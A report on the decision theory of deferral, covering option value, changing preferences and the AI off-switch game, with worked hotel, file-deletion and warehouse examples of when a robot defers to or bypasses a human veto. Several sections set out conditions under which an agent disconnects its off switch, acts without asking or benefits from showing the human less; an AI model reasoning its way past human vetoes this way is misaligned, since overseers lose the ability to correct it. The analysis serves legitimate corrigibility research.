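Rob needs even less to accept Alice's veto. Suppose she has only an estimate of U, the booking's utility to her, and vetoes the booking when she expects U to be negative. If Rob totally trusts her, it expects U to be at least 0 when she approves and at most 0 when she refuses, so deferring is at least as good as booking outright or switching off. But Rob needs to trust her in this way only about U, and only at the threshold of 0. It can let her veto the hotel booking even if it thinks her judgment about restaurants is poor.

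### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Good's theorem assumes that the later self will have the same options. In practice, some actions permanently rule out others, and some opportunities shrink while the agent waits. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry, in work published the same year, studied how this affects decisions about developing natural areas.

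Suppose the owner of a site can develop it now for a payoff of 10, or next year for 8. Preserving it instead will be worth 30 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7. She will find out which by next year, and she can't undo development.

If she has to settle the matter today, preserving the site for good is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9, so she develops it and gets 10. If she waits, she can preserve the site if it proves valuable and develop it if it doesn't:

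0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 8 = 9 + 5.6 = 14.6.

Waiting is worth 4.6 more than the better of the two immediate choices. Economists call this gain *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In a conventional analysis, which compares only developing with preserving, the development passes because 10 is more than 9. It fails the stricter test the chapter recommends, in which developing now also has to beat waiting.

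The gain from waiting requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. If the owner already knew what the site was worth, she would gain nothing by waiting. If she could restore a developed site next year at no cost, she could develop it now and still change her mind. If she learned nothing by next year, waiting would be worth at most 9, which is 1 less than developing today.

In this example, waiting is much better than deciding now. Even if the payoff from developing next year fell from 8 to 1.5, the owner would still do slightly better to wait. If that payoff stayed at 8 but the chance that the site is valuable fell from 0.3 to 0.1, waiting would be worth 10.2.

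She would do even better to get the information today, which would be worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16, or 1.4 more than waiting for it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, separates option value from the value of information in the whole decision and finds that the value of information sets a limit on option value. Some of his conclusions need changing if the owner can develop part of the site.

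A veto usually keeps options open, because doing nothing today tends to leave the action available tomorrow. But doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy: money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but waiting may do permanent damage to the climate. Similarly, building nothing isn't the cautious option for an owner whose site would flood next winter without a sea wall.

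There isn't much evidence on how large these gains are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more. It also describes Corrigan and colleagues' survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. To give up a year's chance to learn, respondents implicitly wanted compensation worth more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvements. The sample is small and the answers are hypothetical, so the Iowa figure shows at most that some people care a good deal about keeping a decision open.

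### When the later self may choose wrongly

So far the site's owner has been sure that she will choose well next year. Suppose instead that with probability q she makes the wrong choice, whichever state the site turns out to be in. A wrong choice means developing a valuable site, for 8, or preserving a worthless one, for 0. If she were certain to choose wrongly, waiting would be worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4. In general it is worth

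(1 − q) × 14.6 + q × 2.4 = 14.6 − 12.2q.

| Probability of a wrong choice | Value of waiting | Better choice today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 13.4 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 10.9 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 9.7 | Develop |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | Develop |

Developing now is worth 10 whatever q is, so the owner should commit to it once q exceeds 4.6 / 12.2, or about 0.38. Leaving the decision to her later self can therefore be better even if that self makes quite a lot of mistakes.

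An unreliable chooser is worse than a reliable chooser with unreliable information. Suppose next year's survey of the site is wrong with probability q, and the owner knows this. For small q she follows the survey, and waiting is worth 14.6 − 12.2q, the same as if her later self chose wrongly with probability q. Once q passes about 0.46, she should preserve the site even if the survey is discouraging. This gives her an expected 9, even when the survey is no better than a coin toss, whereas a later self who chooses at random gets 8.5.

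The kind of mistake she makes also matters. If she errs only by developing valuable sites, waiting is worth 14.6 − 6.6q, where q is now the chance of that mistake, and she should wait unless q exceeds about 0.70. If q is 1, she will develop the site next year whatever she learns, so the information doesn't affect her choice and waiting is worth 8.

### Changing preferences

A later self can also depart from the plan because it wants something else. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asks whether a person who makes the best plan for the future will keep to it if everything turns out as expected. He concludes that she generally won't, because people give less weight to satisfactions that are further away, and the distances change as time passes.

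Suppose Alice can spend her holiday money on a trip in June, with a utility of 60, or save it for a better trip in July, with a utility of 80. She counts anything that isn't immediate at 0.7 of its value. In March neither trip is immediate, so she compares 42 with 56 and plans to go in July. When June comes, she has learned nothing new, but she now compares 60 with 56 and spends the money.

Strotz shows that the conflict disappears if people discount the future at a constant rate. If each month's delay reduces a trip's value by a tenth, then in June the July trip is worth 72 and the June trip 60, and the ratio is the same when Alice compares them in March. He calls this a very special form of discounting that needs a rationale to seem realistic, and he then offers one.

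Someone who foresees the conflict can respond in two ways. She can *precommit*, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz opens his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his men to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Or she can accept that her later self will make its own choice, in which case she picks the best plan that her later self will actually follow. This is the same backward reasoning that Gallow describes as orthodox.

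Strotz sets risk and uncertainty aside, so his planner loses nothing by committing in advance, whereas the site's owner would lose the chance to use what she learns. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies the reason to keep options open by examining how people rank *sets* of options from which they will choose later. A person with a preference for flexibility never ranks a set below any of its subsets, and may rank two sets combined above either one alone. For a site owner who trusts her later self, being able only to preserve is worth 9, being able only to develop next year is worth 8, and having both options is worth 14.6.

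This ranking can reverse when the later self is unreliable. Once q passes about 0.46, the owner would rather have "preserve" as her only option next year than have both options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer commitment. A person in this model acts as if she had coherent beliefs about what her later preferences might be.

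The "wrong" choices behind q are wrong by the present self's standard. In March, Alice regards spending the money in June as a lapse, but in June she may not, and Strotz finds nothing obviously irrational in being at odds with oneself over time. If her preferences change because she has discovered that she hates crowded July beaches, locking up the money stops her from acting on what she has learned. In March, she can't always tell whether a later change in her preferences will be a lapse or a result of learning something.

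*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) combines temptation and new information in one model. The earlier self is the principal and the later self is the agent. The later self learns how much it needs money now, which nobody else can observe, but it always wants to spend more than the earlier self would like. If others could observe the need, the earlier self could write a rule such as "spend more only if the roof leaks" and would face no tradeoff between commitment and flexibility. Because they can't, the earlier self has to decide which amounts of spending to allow.

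In the model, the earlier self values spending c now and saving k for later at θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures the present need. The later self values the same pair at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is between 0 and 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation.

Suppose Alice has 100 to divide between June and July, and U and W are both logarithms. Her need in June will be either ordinary (θ = 0.5) or urgent (θ = 1.5). In March she wants to spend 33 in June if the need is ordinary and 60 if it is urgent. With β at 0.6, her June self would spend 45 or 71 if left free. But if Alice decides in March to allow only 33 or 60, her June self will pick the amount she wanted in March in each case, so the restriction removes the effect of temptation and keeps all the useful flexibility. With an ordinary need she would like to spend 45, but 60 is so far above that that she settles for 33.

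This stops working if temptation is stronger. At a β of 0.5, June Alice would ideally spend 50 on an ordinary need, and if offered 33 or 60 she takes 60. March Alice then has to depart from her ideal amounts to get June Alice to choose differently for an ordinary need and a greater one. If β falls below the ratio of the two levels of need, which is one third here, Amador and colleagues show that March Alice does best to allow a single amount and give up flexibility.

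When need can take any value in a range, there are no gaps between the cases to exploit. Amador and colleagues find conditions under which the best device is a minimum level of savings, with a free choice above it. They reason that a later self who spends at the top of the range spends more than the earlier self would want in any circumstances, so the earlier self loses nothing by forbidding it. They note that the same trade-off arises when voters cap a government's spending, or when a firm delegates to a better-informed but biased manager.

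They also claimed that with two levels of need the earlier self never gains by making the later self waste money. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected this in *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility*, showing that deliberate waste can be part of the best arrangement with two levels of need, and that the earlier self may impose it on the most urgent need even when need varies continuously. A savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal works this way, because the penalty can be worth paying in an emergency but not on an ordinary day.

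## A human who sometimes refuses by mistake

Theorem 1 assumed a human who approves every good action and vetoes every bad one. To show where this assumption fails, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They argue that putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, and if something were wrong with its driving, the toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the trouble is the toddler's limited reasoning.

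Most principals fall between the toddler and a perfectly rational Alice. Whether a robot should defer to them depends on how often they make mistakes, which mistakes they make, and how unsure the robot is to begin with.

### Theorem 2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* human, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She approves an action worth U to her with probability

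π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows without limit her answer approaches a coin toss. With β at 10, Alice would refuse a hotel worth 5 to her 38 per cent of the time, a hotel worth 20 about 12 per cent of the time, and a hotel worth 60 only once in 400 times.

Theorem 2 gives Δ, the robot's incentive to defer, when its credences about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

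Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is a *correction*, meaning the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a veto corrects it. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so an approval corrects it. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

The other term is what the robot gains because Alice's answers depend on U. The slope of π, written π′, is how much her chance of approving rises with each extra unit of utility. Its average, E[π′], is a rough measure of how closely her answers follow U. The term includes σ² because answers that follow U are more useful when the robot is more uncertain about U. For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)] / β, which is small if she is very erratic or if she gives almost the same answer whatever U is. If E[π′] is negative,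 she tends to refuse better actions more often than worse ones, and the robot should not defer to her.

The proof rests on a property of bell curves, that E[U × π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, acting outright is worth μ, and subtracting it leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a veto. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and E[π] is the probability that she corrects the robot by approving. (The paper's proof sketch swaps these two cases, but the theorem itself is right.)

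Suppose Rob's credences about the hotel have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. The table gives rounded figures for increasingly erratic versions of Alice.

| β | Chance that she refuses a hotel worth 20 | Gain because her answers follow U | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.04 | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 12% | 5.62 | 3.52 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 27% | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0 |
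| 40 | 38% | 2.33 | 4.41 | −2.08 |
| No limit (coin toss) | 50% | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Rob is indifferent when β is 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this boundary for a range of cases. Deferring is better than the alternatives when β is less than σ² / (2|μ|). This formula follows from comparing a good hotel, worth u, with a bad one, worth −u. If μ is positive, Rob thinks the good hotel is e^(2μu/σ²) times as likely as the bad one, but Alice is e^(u/β) times as likely to refuse the bad one. These factors cancel when β equals σ² / (2μ). A hotel she has refused is then just as likely to be worth u as −u, so its expected value is 0.

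In the formula, the largest β that Rob can accept depends heavily on how confident Rob is. If σ falls from 20 to 5, that limit falls from 20 to 1.25, and an Alice with a β of 1.25 refuses less than 2 per cent of the time when a hotel is worth 5. The toddler's car is an extreme case, with a small σ, a positive μ and a passenger whose β is enormous. At the other extreme, if μ is 0, Rob can defer to anyone whose answers follow U at all, because it has no better option.

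### An error rate of one per cent

Neth models a simpler kind of mistake and gets a more worrying result. In his model, Alice sends a *misleading signal* with probability ε, meaning an approval or refusal that doesn't match her preference. Unlike the noisily rational human, she is as likely to do this with a wonderful hotel as with a mediocre one.

A bad line might turn a human's "yes" into "no". She might also lie for strategic reasons, or deceive herself about what she wants. Neth thinks an engineer could perhaps fix the line, but that self-deception is harder to fix.

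Take his confident case again, with U spread evenly from −10 to 90. A good hotel, which has probability 0.9, is worth 45 on average, and a bad one −5. If Rob defers, it books a good hotel unless Alice refuses by mistake, and books a bad one only if she approves by mistake:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking outright is worth 40. Deferring is therefore worse as soon as ε exceeds 0.5 / 41, or about 1.2 per cent.

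This is exactly the error rate at which a refusal stops making the hotel look bad. The refused hotels contribute

0.9 × ε × 45 + 0.1 × (1 − ε) × (−5) = 41ε − 0.5

to the expected utility of booking, and this becomes positive at the same value of ε.

Alice is still a good judge at that point, since nine of every ten refusals are correct. But each correct refusal avoids an average loss of only 5, while each mistaken one gives up a gain of 45, so one mistake cancels nine correct refusals.

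Neth says he can build a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident, so his argument still works if 1.2 per cent is too pessimistic about Alice. If the range of U is still 100 wide and Rob's credence q that the hotel is bad is at most one half, the highest error rate at which Rob will defer is q² / (q² + (1 − q)²). With Rob's original credence of 0.4, that is 31 per cent. With a credence of 0.01, it is about one mistake in 9,800.

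Neth's assumption that mistakes are equally likely at all stakes matters a lot. If Alice is noisily rational instead, confident Rob will defer to her until β reaches about 6.6. An Alice with that β refuses about 5 per cent of good hotels and approves about a third of bad ones, so she errs far more often than the Alice whom Rob ignored above. Her mistakes do less damage because they mostly concern hotels that are only slightly good or bad. Mistakes from misheard answers probably fit Neth's model better, while mistakes in hard choices probably fit the noisily rational model better.

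### Listening and obeying

Neth's result may seem to contradict Good's theorem. Rob can do worse by asking Alice, even though her answer is free information and Rob meets all the theorem's conditions.

Neth's explanation is that deferring involves more than learning. An agent that only listens can still choose from all its original options after hearing the answer, but an agent that defers must obey, so it can no longer book after a refusal. Good's theorem shows that listening never lowers expected utility, but it doesn't cover an agent that gives up some of its options by asking.

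Suppose Alice's error rate is 2 per cent. After a refusal, Rob would still expect the hotel to be worth about 2.8, so if it were free to choose, it would book regardless of her answer. Listening is then worth 40, the same as booking without asking, while obeying is worth 40.5 − 0.82, or 39.68. At an error rate of 1 per cent, listening and obeying are worth the same, because Rob would expect the hotel to be worth −0.8 after a refusal and would drop the booking even if it were free to choose.

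When the human is perfectly rational, nobody needs this distinction, since a robot that listens will always do what she says. Once she makes mistakes, it separates two kinds of off switch. If the switch cuts the power, Rob must decide beforehand whether to leave it connected, and a high enough error rate gives Rob a reason to disconnect it. If the switch only sends Rob a message, Rob has no reason to disconnect it, but may carry on after Alice presses it. Neth calls an agent's incentive to listen "cold comfort" in these circumstances. (He also argues that some agents would rather not listen at all, for reasons unrelated to human error.)

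### Which mistakes matter

Wängberg and colleagues set out to cover every kind of human error at once. A human with two choices can go wrong only by picking the worse one, so they call her *p-rational* if she picks the better one with probability p. Because game theory assumes rational players, they treat her as a rational player whose goal is uncertain. She wants what is good for her with probability p and the exact opposite with probability 1 − p.

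The robot could then be in any of four situations, since the action is either good or bad and the human either helps the robot or works against it. She and the robot have the same payoffs when she helps and opposite payoffs when she works against it. Their Theorem 9, which contains the formula for deferring given earlier, shows that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, her chances of judging a good action and a bad one correctly, and the average value of each kind of action.

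Acting outright is better than deferring if the value the robot expects to lose through mistaken refusals is greater than the harm it expects correct refusals to prevent. (The formula printed in their Corollary 10 leaves out the mistaken refusals. Both of its terms are zero or negative, so as printed it would never favour acting outright.)

Alice may be better at judging good hotels than bad ones, or the reverse, and in Neth's confident case this matters a lot. If she never refuses a good hotel by mistake, Rob should defer to her even if she approves 99 per cent of the bad ones, because her rare refusals can only help. If she instead refuses every bad hotel but also 2 per cent of the good ones, Rob should not defer. An optimistic agent will therefore accept a veto from someone who almost never uses it, and avoid one from a careful person who catches every mistake but raises a few false alarms.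 Alice's company may well prefer to put the careful person in charge.

Wängberg and colleagues' result averages over all good actions, so it overstates the loss when mistakes mostly concern actions of little value, although they claim it holds for any pattern of beliefs and irrationality. For the noisily rational Alice with β at 6.6, the formula implies that Rob loses about 1.7 by deferring, when Rob actually breaks even.

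If mistaken refusals are the main problem, Rob can ask Alice to confirm them. Suppose he cancels the booking only if she refuses twice, and that her mistakes are independent. He then loses a good hotel with probability ε², and deferring is worth 40.5 − ε − 40ε². This stays above 40 until ε reaches 10 per cent, so asking once for confirmation raises the error rate Rob can accept from 1.2 to 10 per cent.

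*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot designed to protect people's ability to achieve their goals. If the robot models people as noisily rational, or as departing from their best choice with some small probability, the paper predicts that it will ask them to confirm a command before it obeys. The paper also predicts that the robot will let people pause it, unless it thinks a pause would temporarily disempower people who rely on it too much.

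Asking Alice to confirm a refusal works well when a bad phone line caused the mistake. It helps much less if she has misread the price, since she will probably misread it again, or if she is deceiving herself. Requiring confirmation also makes a switch worse in an emergency, because someone has to press it twice.

### Learning from someone who makes mistakes

So far this report has taken Rob's credences as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as "I prefer this hotel to that one", which may contain mistakes. From these comparisons, the robot estimates a range of plausible utilities for every option, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process. It can then carry out a new option, leave things as they are, or defer to her.

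The human makes mistakes because random noise is added to the utility of each option when she compares them. If two options are equally good, she picks at random, and the larger the difference in utility, the more reliably she picks the better one.

| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain of her utilities |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
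| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is sometimes optimal |

Neth's argument concerns the bottom right-hand cell, where the robot has to compare the same gains and losses as before.

The paper also reports 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, using methods of varying accuracy, sometimes deferred, and their decisions differed little. The first result follows from the theorem, so it is better read as a check on the theory than as evidence about deployed systems. The second is more useful because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty can be good enough, and exact calculation is slow.

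In this model the human gains nothing by lying about her preferences, because the robot has the same goals as she does. This removes one source of misleading signals that Neth describes, at least when the human knows what she wants and believes that the robot shares her goals.

Alice may also seem to make mistakes because she can't tell two options apart when the difference between them is small. Rob learns something true if she can say so, but if it insists on a yes or no, her answer is partly noise. In a variant of the game where she can decline to choose, Rob can judge deferring by either the worse or the better of the two possible outcomes. Using the worse one is more cautious and makes Rob defer less often. Rob must still be uncertain to accept supervision from a human with this limitation.

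Alice may also see the difference and still have no overall preference. Rob's hotel might be clearly better for her sleep but clearly worse for her budget, and she may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between such options may choose at random, so Alice might approve the hotel on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single scale of value will conclude that she is unreliable, and so have less reason to defer to her.

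Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences for training language models this way, by asking people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the two are incomparable. They propose letting the human's preferences be incomplete and having the robot learn several utilities at once. In the signalling game with several utilities, a robot uncertain about a rational human never finds an option clearly better than deferring. But it may find options that it can't rank against deferring, so it isn't guaranteed to defer.

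### When the robot is right not to defer

An obvious objection is that this may not be a problem, because if Alice is unreliable, perhaps Rob shouldn't always defer to her, just as a car shouldn't obey a toddler. Neth attributes the objection to an anonymous referee and notes that Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot should not always defer to people who behave irrationally.

Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally given its own beliefs. Rob was nearly sure that the hotel was good, so it thinks a refusal is quite likely a mistake. From anyone else's point of view, ignoring Alice is reasonable if Rob's *prior*, meaning the credences it started with, was reasonable, but it can be very bad if the prior was strange. Rob will be just as confident in either case.

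Suppose Alice's error rate is 5 per cent and the hotel would make her miserable. If Rob's credences were spread from −40 to 60, he would ask her and would probably drop the booking. If they were spread from −10 to 90, he would book without asking. Alice's preferences and error rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from Rob's prior.

Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. The game's appeal was that designers could rely on people to make up for a goal they couldn't write down. If people make mistakes, designers have to worry about the prior too, and a prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

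"Just as hard" may go too far for a case like the hotel. If Alice's error rate is 5 per cent and the range is 100 wide, Rob will defer as long as its credence that the hotel is bad is between about 0.19 and one half. The designer only has to find a prior that is doubtful enough, not the right one. That is much harder when nobody has foreseen the action, as in an example Neth borrows from Russell, where a robot's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange.

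Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot is 99 per cent sure that people would accept an orange sky, in which case the plan is worth 100. Its decision depends on how bad it thinks the remaining possibility is:

| Value of the plan if people would hate an orange sky | Value of acting outright | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 98.5 | 0.5% |
| −500 | 94 | 4.8% |
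| −5,000 | 49 | 34% |

The robot is equally confident in every row. In the bottom row it would consult even quite unreliable people, because a correct refusal would prevent a disaster. In the top row it would go ahead without consulting a person who refused just one good plan in a hundred. Designers who never thought about the colour of the sky probably haven't checked which row their robot is in.

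They could instead try to program the robot to ignore the possibility that people send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work. It might not be feasible, depending on how they train the robot, and a robot that couldn't imagine people misrepresenting what they want would do badly at many useful tasks. His example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them.

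Designers might also choose a prior that favours deferring, especially when the stakes are high. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether they could build such priors from what they know about human preferences. This would move the robot towards the bottom row of the table by making it take rare disasters more seriously than its evidence requires. The robot would then also ask about many harmless plans, and would lose some good ones to mistaken refusals.

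Neth accepts that an agent might defer in almost every case, but he thinks the exceptions matter because one of them could be irreversible. He also sees no good reason to expect them to be extremely rare, given how often people misreport what they want.

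## An agent that knows things the human does not

An agent can have a reason to avoid a veto even when the human never makes a mistake. In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each side has private information. It keeps the other favourable assumptions: the human is perfectly rational, answering is no burden to her, and she and the agent want the same thing.

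### The partially observable game

The game starts with a randomly chosen *state*, which determines how good the action would be. The human and the agent each make a private observation, which may reveal only part of the state. They then move as in the original off-switch game and receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's move for every observation the player could make. Garber and colleagues look for an *optimal policy pair*, a pair of policies with the highest expected payoff. This is like Alice and Rob agreeing on the best plan before either sees anything, then carrying it out without talking.

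In the paper's first example, recast here with Alice and Rob, Alice wants Rob to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Rob has code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only Rob knows which.

| Alice's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
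|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code run on the newer system just fails to delete the files. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

If Rob always asks, Alice learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

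Alice and Rob do better if Rob runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Alice gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal policy pair.

When Rob has legacy code, it acts without giving Alice the chance to refuse, because she would refuse only on version 1.0, where legacy code is worth 3. So E[U given veto] is 3, and Rob expects to lose 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by letting her veto. Alice's refusal is right on her evidence, since for all she knows the code will crash her computer, but it is wrong given what Rob knows, because Rob can infer from it that she has version 1.0, where the code would work.

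This differs from the problem of a human who sometimes refuses by mistake. Asking Alice to confirm her refusal wouldn't help, because she would refuse again for the same good reason. Choosing a more careful person wouldn't help either.

### What a request tells the human

In the optimal plan, Rob asks only about modern code, so Alice can infer from a request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication. Alice would learn nothing from a request if Rob always made one.

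Rob could instead ask Alice only about legacy code. She would then approve on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0, but Rob would have to decide alone about modern code, and the expected payoff would be only 0.75. The best plan uses Alice's knowledge where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

A request that the human doesn't understand as a signal may be useless. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The robot can carry out a planned grasp or pay 100 to ask its operator, but it cannot cancel the grasp itself. The grasp is worth −840 if the bracket is failing and 430 if the shelf is sound. The operator can't read the sensors, and her credence that there is a hazard is 0.3. She therefore expects the grasp to be worth

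0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,

and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot foresees this, doesn't ask, and topples the stack.

The operator would stop the grasp if her credence in a hazard were above about 0.34. If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has seen a hazard, being asked would raise her credence to 1. The robot is unsure how much she minds accidents, and gives a probability of 0.5 to her being someone who would stop the grasp. Even so, asking about a known hazard would then be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 more than going ahead.

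Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from accidents or from earlier requests. Here the operator decides whether she is willing to step in before she sees the current request, so a request can change her mind only for the next round, which could be too late to protect someone standing in the aisle.

Garber and colleagues also study a human who infers nothing from being asked and relies only on her own observation. They think this is more realistic, citing experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps about each other. Optimal policy pairs can also be very hard to compute. Deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. In the file example, however, an Alice who infers nothing from requests gives the same answers, so Rob still runs legacy code without asking.

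### Changing what each side knows

If the human's observation already reveals everything the agent's observation reveals about the state, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always defers. The original off-switch game is an example. If the agent's observation already reveals everything the human's does about the state, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent never defers. These two extreme cases don't require either of them to know the whole state.

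Garber and colleagues show that Rob sometimes defers less, rather than more, when Alice learns more or when Rob learns less.

Their example of a better-informed human has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Alice's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If Alice can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on either kind of version 1 and approves on version 2.0. Rob's best policy is to ask about both types of code, for an expected payoff of 1. (One of the paper's appendices gives 2/3, but the table and the main text give 1.)

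If she can see the full number, she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. These answers are right for code B, but for code A they are wrong on 1.0, where she refuses a payoff of 1, and on 1.1, where she approves a payoff of −2. Rob now does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, although Rob asks half as often.

In the example of a less-informed agent, Rob can offer to fix all the bugs in Alice's program, at the risk of adding new ones. Alice is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. Rob's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively to a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. If Rob can tell all three levels apart, it asks Alice when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. If Rob can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only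 when there are few and otherwise goes ahead, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Better information never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair, according to a theorem that Garber and colleagues take from earlier work in game theory. "Better" here means that the better observations can be turned into the worse ones by adding noise to each player's observation, without using one player's observation to alter the other's.

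The condition matters because two people may together know all the facts but be unable to combine them. Suppose an action is worth 2 if two coins land differently and −1 if they match. If Alice sees one coin and Rob the other, they can get at most 0.75 on average. If Alice learns only whether the coins match and Rob sees nothing, they can average 1 despite knowing less in total, because whether the coins match determines the action's value.

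The theorem also requires the human to take account of when the agent asks. If she goes only by her own observation, extra information can leave both of them worse off. One of the paper's examples has three equally likely situations, and only the human can observe anything about which one holds. The action is worth 1 in the first and −4 in the third. In the second, it is worth 2 or −3, and only the agent knows which. If she can't tell the first two situations apart, she approves in both, and the agent switches itself off whenever the second would be worth −3, so the payoff is 1/2. If she can tell them apart, she refuses in the second because its average is negative. The payoff then drops to 1/3, so an agent that could choose what to show her would have a reason to show her less.

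### How limited communication can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that letting Rob tell Alice slightly more when it makes a request can make it ask less often, though one might expect the opposite. Their proof uses a table of abstract payoffs, which is easier to follow as a story about hotels.

Suppose Rob has found a hotel for Alice's holiday. It is a city hotel with probability 0.5, a seaside hotel with probability 0.25 and a mountain hotel with probability 0.25. Only Rob knows which. Alice is equally likely to want each of the four things in the table, and only she knows what she wants.

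| What Alice wants | Seaside hotel | Mountain hotel | City hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sea | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| The mountains | −40 | 20 | −2 |
| A city | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| Any break at all | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Rob can attach a label to its request, and the two of them can agree beforehand what each label means. The best plan depends on how many labels there are.

| Labels available | Best joint plan | Expected payoff |
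|---|---|---|
| One | Ask about every hotel | 7.5 |
| Two | Ask about seaside and mountain hotels, book city hotels outright | 9.875 |
| Three | Ask about every hotel | 10.375 |

Alice learns nothing from a single label, so she approves only if she would accept any break. Rob could book city hotels without asking for her approval, but this would reduce the expected payoff slightly, to 7.375.

With two labels, Rob can tell Alice when a hotel is by the sea and when it is in the mountains, and she answers correctly about both, but no label is left for city hotels. If Rob asks about a city hotel under the mountain label, Alice approves when she wants the mountains, and the booking is worth −2. She refuses when she wants a city, though the booking would have been worth 3. A city hotel is then worth 4.5 on average, compared with 4.75 if Rob books it without asking. So Rob stops asking about city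 hotels, which are half of the hotels it finds.

With a third label, Alice can answer correctly about city hotels too. They now bring 5.75 on average, and Rob goes back to asking every time.

(In the paper's version, a city hotel would be worth 2 rather than 3 to an Alice who wants a city. The best plan with two labels then ties with asking about everything, so the example doesn't quite prove the claim. Changing this one number breaks the tie.)

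Garber and colleagues can make the drop in deference as large as they like. As seaside and mountain hotels become rarer and their stakes rise in proportion, Rob asks about a smaller share of hotels once it has the second label. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

Restricting what Alice can tell Rob may also make Rob defer less. But in the paper's example, when Rob stops asking Alice, it mostly switches itself off instead, so deferring less doesn't always mean going ahead without her approval.

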